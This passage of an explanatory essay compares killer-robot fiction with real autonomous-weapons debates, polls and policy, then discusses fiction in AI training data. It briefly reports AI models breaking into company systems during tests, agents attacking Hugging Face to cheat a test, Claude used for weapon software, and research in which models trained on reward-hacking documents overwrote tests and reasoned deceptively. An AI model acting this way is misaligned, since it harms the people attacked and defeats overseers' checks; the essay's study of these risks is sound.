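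| ***WarGames*** | The computer already has access to missiles | Barriers between a phone line and the launch system | Break-ins from outside, and a machine that confuses a test with reality |
| ***The Terminator*** | Skynet runs its own factories | Mines, power, chips and repairs after a nuclear war | Armed forces that hand decisions to machines |
| ***Slaughterbots*** | A company mass-produces drones | Supply of explosives, failed tests and most defences | Cheap drones, and software that anyone can copy to many machines |

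In all five, the hardware works. Nobody waits for a kit that never arrives, as the reporter Matt Smith did, or watches a prototype fly its route correctly and then hit the ground. Film-makers have good reason to leave out these setbacks, since months of soldering would be dull to watch, but viewers may get the impression that a weapon is nearly finished once somebody has thought of it.

In *The Terminator*, Skynet builds robots after a war that would probably have destroyed the power grids and chip factories it needed. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, told the Council on Foreign Relations that robots that build and launch other robots are not a near-term prospect. He thinks the real change is in where people are involved.

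*R.U.R.* considers how robots would reproduce without people more carefully than most later stories do. The robots win the war but cannot replace themselves when they wear out, because one of the humans has burned the only instructions for making them. Timothy B. Lee similarly argues that machines and textbooks would not be enough to restart the chip industry. Colossus avoids the problem by keeping people alive and ordering them to do its building work.

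*WarGames* has also aged well because its computer treats the game and the war as the same thing. The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026 made a similar mistake.

None of the five works is mainly about a person using an AI to write weapon software, although this is now the best-documented case. *Slaughterbots* comes closest, because its danger comes from human buyers. Specialists argued publicly about how realistic it was.

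### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had the idea for the film partly because of an older one, The Terminator. In an interview with Crowder (2017), he described meeting a senior Pentagon official who said that his experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell was worried instead that once a weapon needs no pilot, the number of people an attacker can kill depends on how many weapons they can buy. He wrote a one-page outline, a production company turned it into a script, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the film. The drones on screen are entirely computer-generated.

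Russell told Crowder that the technology was already feasible. He thought his group could build a single drone in a few months that would enter a building, recognise a particular person's face and give them a rose. A small, mass-produced weapon would take more work, but he guessed that a wartime crash programme could develop one in less than two years. The drones would not have to be very reliable, because an attacker could launch so many.

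Scharre replied in December 2017. A notice of his article from CNAS (2017), the think tank where he worked, calls the film "very much science fiction" and describes its central premise as armed forces building these drones and terrorists quickly getting hold of them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Debating Slaughterbots*, he argued that weapons of the kind the drones would carry often appear in war zones such as Syria but are hard to get in developed countries and hard to smuggle in. He accepted that smaller drone attacks were a serious threat and were already happening, but he did not think terrorists could realistically use tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.

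Scharre and Russell agreed about much of the engineering. In the introduction to a later reply published by CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about how institutions will respond. He expected governments to control dangerous materials and develop defences. Russell knew of no effective defence against a large swarm and wanted a treaty to keep such weapons off the market before armed forces bought them in bulk.

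Russell told Crowder that someone with a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, who would be more effective for the time being. Autonomy becomes necessary with tens of thousands of drones, because nobody could find enough pilots. By his account, then, the danger in the film depends on mass production. He compared a treaty to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has stopped companies from selling chemical weapons in large quantities, though it has not made them hard to make.

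The evidence since 2017 supports Russell on software. By September 2026, an AI model had passed Andon Labs' office test, in which a drone had to do nearly the same job as Russell's drone with a rose. The evidence also supports Scharre's argument about materials and supply. The groups that used Claude for weapon software already had hardware expertise, and no attack on the scale shown in the film is publicly known. Scharre's argument about defences is harder to judge because armed forces keep many of them secret.

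### Whether films make people oppose autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch (2019) reports that Ipsos surveyed people in 26 countries in December 2018 and found that 61% opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 22% supported them. Ipsos repeated the survey in 28 countries about two years later, with almost the same result. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for both polls. A sponsor with a cause may choose favourable wording, but academic surveys have also found more opposition than support.

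These polls measure opposition without identifying its cause. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether science fiction was responsible. They published the experiment in 2018 and summarise it in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's opinions.

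Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger when the film questions came first. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their fears in their own words, few mentioned fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons.

Young and Carpenter controlled the order of the questions in their experiment, so a difference between the two halves of the sample would be evidence that the order had an effect. They did not control how many films each person had seen. Heavy viewers may oppose these weapons because of the films, but they may also differ from other people in age, politics or interest in technology. People who already worry about robots may also be more likely to watch films about them.

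The size of the sample matters too. If opinion is evenly divided and each group contains n people, chance alone will usually keep the gap between the groups within about

1.96 × √(0.5/n)

With 500 people in each half, chance could produce a gap of about six percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The result for heavy viewers is less certain, as is any result for a small part of a sample. If heavy viewers were a tenth of the sample, to take a hypothetical figure, each half would contain only 50 of them, and chance could produce a gap of nearly 20 points.

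Young and Carpenter conclude that killer-robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population. This is a reasonable conclusion about the effect of a reminder during a survey, but too strong about the effect of a lifetime of films. Most Americans had probably absorbed the idea of the Terminator long before the survey, sometimes from jokes and news pictures rather than the film itself. Reminding them of it may change little, even if the idea influenced them years ago.

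The finding about the label is firmer because an earlier analysis gave the same result. Carpenter writes that people also support a ban campaign equally whether or not its name contains the words "killer robots". She argues that campaigners express an existing fear rather than create one, although the name seems to affect press coverage.

Arguments about need affect opinion more than the weapon's name, which Young and Carpenter varied. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, discusses his own experiments in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). He gave Americans different reasons why such weapons might be necessary, for example that other countries were developing them or that they would protect American troops. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

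In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter agreed that context matters but objected to Horowitz's method. The disagreement has legal consequences because the laws of war appeal to "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty covers a weapon. Carpenter's 2013 survey found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons. Both results can be correct, because a person may consider a weapon wrong and still want it if an enemy has one. A survey that asks only about that situation would miss the moral objection.

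Survey evidence also suggests that most people do not think first of fiction when asked about AI, though robots are a common image. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom for *Scary Robots*. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% mentioned robots. Only 14, about 2%, mentioned fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*.

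The survey also asked about eight hopes and fears, and the table shows the two most relevant. People rated their feelings and expectations on ten-point scales, and only answers near the ends of the scales count here.

| | Had heard the idea | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI might make computers more powerful than people** | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
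| **AI might provide smarter weapons and strengthen the military** | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |

Cave and colleagues had intended the statement about weapons as a hope, but twice as many respondents were concerned as excited. They suggest that respondents may not have identified with the military or may have had ethical objections to machines that kill, either of which could be true without any influence from films.

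Differences between groups also do not settle whether fiction shapes concern about AI. Men were more likely than women to have heard that computers might become more powerful than people, and Cave and colleagues note that science fiction has mostly targeted adolescent boys. But poorer and less educated people were less likely to have heard it, even though British tabloids often illustrate stories about AI with pictures from *The Terminator*. If these images were the main influence, those groups would probably have been more likely to have heard it. AI researchers also rank the risks of AI in broadly the same way as the public, and although they watch films too, they have other knowledge to draw on.

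In an experiment by psychologists, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer idea afterwards of what such robots are than people who watched a different film. This suggests that films can affect people's understanding of robots, but a clearer idea of robots need not make people more afraid of them.

### Documented effects on policy

The best-known case began in June 1983, when Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on its opening weekend. According to MEL Magazine, on June 8 he described the plot to a room of officials and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think." On September 17, 1984, after fifteen months of memos and meetings, Reagan signed a directive on computer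 security, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984).

According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), Vessey had passed the question to Donald Latham, a former National Security Agency (NSA) analyst who became the directive's main author. According to FindLaw, a few scientists had worried about network security since the first networks were built, and American intelligence was already exploiting similar weaknesses in Russia and China. The film therefore prompted the president's question, but specialists who already knew the answer wrote the policy. They might have persuaded him without the film, though probably not as soon.

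New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. The evidence is good for a claim of this kind, because named people asked and answered a specific question on known dates. However, most retellings rely on Kaplan's book, so they don't confirm each other. The directive also put the NSA in charge of securing private as well as government computers, even though the agency was not allowed to spy on Americans, and Congress passed a law to override that part.

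There is much less evidence that *Slaughterbots* changed policy. *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) reports that Russell presented the film in Geneva in November 2017, at a campaign event during the first formal expert talks on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018) records that the experts recommended ten more days of talks in 2018 and that governments agreed. Russell called this "a small victory". But governments had arranged the meeting before the film came out, and most delegates presumably arrived with instructions. No delegation is known to have changed its position because of the film. Hundreds of thousands of people watched it online within weeks, so it may have influenced public attention more than the talks.

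For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter attended campaign events and interviewed leading campaigners. The paper is one of the few studies of this subject based on direct observation of campaigners. These methods can show how campaigners use and think about science fiction, but they are less suited to determining whether a reference to a film changed a government's vote.

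Officials who oppose a ban also refer to *The Terminator*. In New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, a 2020 State Department paper, Christopher Ford complained that policy debates had to struggle through "endless Terminator tropes", for which he blamed activists. Yet the 1991 sequel also tells a hopeful story, in which people reprogram a Terminator to protect a boy and it obeys him. In written statements to the Geneva talks between 2014 and 2022, the United States similarly promised that autonomous weapons would protect people from harm, carry out commanders' orders and use force with superhuman accuracy. However, officials could have made each of these promises without having seen the film.

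In 2023, a White House official connected a film with President Joe Biden's AI policy. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, at Camp David. Reed said the film gave Biden more to worry about if he wasn't already concerned. He also mentioned fake images and cloned voices that the president had seen and heard. That October, Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. The film may have added to his concern, but it can't have started the administration's work on AI, because Biden had joined a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies in May, two months before the film opened.

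| Claim | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| ***WarGames* led Reagan to order a review of computer security** | A specific question and answer with named people and dates | Fairly strong, though it depends heavily on one book |
| ***WarGames* determined what the directive contained** | The directive followed the review | Weak, because specialists already had the concerns |
| ***Slaughterbots* changed the Geneva talks** | Russell showed it during the meeting | Very weak |
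| ***The Terminator* affects how officials talk about these weapons** | Officials on both sides of the debate mention it | Strong for language, weak for decisions |
| ***Mission: Impossible* led to Biden's executive order** | One official's remark | Weak, because the work had already begun |

### Whether fiction distracts or explains

Reynolds (2023) worries that references to *The Terminator* hide the ways armed forces are more likely to use AI soon. In 2016, General Paul Selva, the second-highest-ranking American officer, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", and Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work wondered how the United States should respond if its competitors built Terminators. An official picturing a Terminator may pay less attention to software that ranks targets or labels images. Claude's electronic-warfare planner could have contributed to a far larger attack than one armed robot could,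 even though it had no body and made no decision to fire.

Fiction can also make people too relaxed. The Pentagon official who reassured Russell saw no problem with autonomous weapons because they did not look like Skynet. A film about a machine that hates people is a poor guide to the risk of a drone mistaking a farmer for a soldier, and it does not address who sold the drone's parts. Cave and colleagues similarly fear that picturing AI as robots could lead people to worry about armed machines rather than biased algorithms.

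Names from fiction can make weak evidence sound stronger. The phrase "Terminator mode" made a Ukrainian drone maker's unconfirmed story memorable without adding any evidence for it. *James Cameron Warns Military AI Could Trigger a Real-Life Skynet* (Kurko, 2025) reports that Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, has warned that AI in weapons could lead to a catastrophe like the one in the film. His fame draws attention to the warning but doesn't make it more likely to be right.

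Fiction can also make abstract dangers easier to discuss. Russell complained in a statement to Gizmodo that ministers and military lawyers were still arguing about whether machines can "truly" make decisions while engineers were developing weapons that anyone could use on a large scale. His film explains in less than eight minutes why it matters that such weapons can be copied cheaply. Reagan also seems to have understood the danger of a computer break-in more easily from a film about a teenager with a modem than he would have from a technical briefing.

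A story's usefulness depends largely on whether it shows how the real danger works. The teenager in *WarGames* reaches a military computer through an outside connection, a weakness that officials then confirmed. *Slaughterbots* correctly shows how software lets one person control many weapons, but its picture of how easily people would obtain them is doubtful. *The Terminator* is less useful for understanding current risks because its machine needs neither customers nor suppliers. Even the best of these stories cannot show how likely an attack is. To judge that, Scharre and Russell had to argue about explosives, factories and defences.

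### Stories in training data

Fiction might also influence AI systems themselves. During pretraining, a language model learns to continue text from a huge collection that includes novels, film summaries and arguments about rogue AI. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant. In many stories, an AI fights back when its owners try to switch it off. A model that has learned this pattern and treats itself as the AI in the story might do the same. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

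Anthropic researchers tested a related idea in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means cheating to get a good score. The researchers continued a model's training on generated documents that described Claude as a model that often cheats but gave no examples to copy. The model became more inclined to flatter users and to reason deceptively, and it sometimes tried to overwrite the tests that checked its code. Further training of the kind used for commercial assistants removed the most serious behaviour, but some milder effects remained.

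Something similar happened by accident with an early version of Claude Opus 4. According to the system card Anthropic published in May 2025, the training data included transcripts from an earlier experiment in which researchers had told Claude a made-up story about its own training. The new model sometimes repeated details of that story as if they were true of itself. Anthropic reported that it had largely fixed the problem before release. This is good evidence that a model can confuse a fictional AI with itself, though the text was a research scenario, not a novel.

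In the most direct test, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Pretraining*) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the training text described AI systems behaving badly or well. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened these differences but did not remove them.

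Because the researchers changed the training text themselves, the results are evidence of an effect and not just a correlation. However, the models were small by current standards, and the documents were descriptions of AI written for the experiment. Nobody has shown what happens when a developer removes only *The Terminator* and everything written about it from the training text. A plot summary may affect a model much less than a document that describes how AI assistants behave.

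Blaming stories for a particular incident is an even bigger step. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to cheat on a test, and training that rewards high scores is a simpler explanation than imitation of Skynet, although the two could reinforce each other.

Filtering hostile AI out of the training text would probably also remove safety research and news reports, which a model needs to recognise dangerous behaviour. Adding examples of AI behaving well looks more promising, given how much it helped in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

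Stories about hostile AI in training data might affect what a model is inclined to do, but they wouldn't improve its ability to write flight software. People who ask an AI for weapon software already have their own reasons for wanting it, so these stories matter mainly for systems that might act without being asked.
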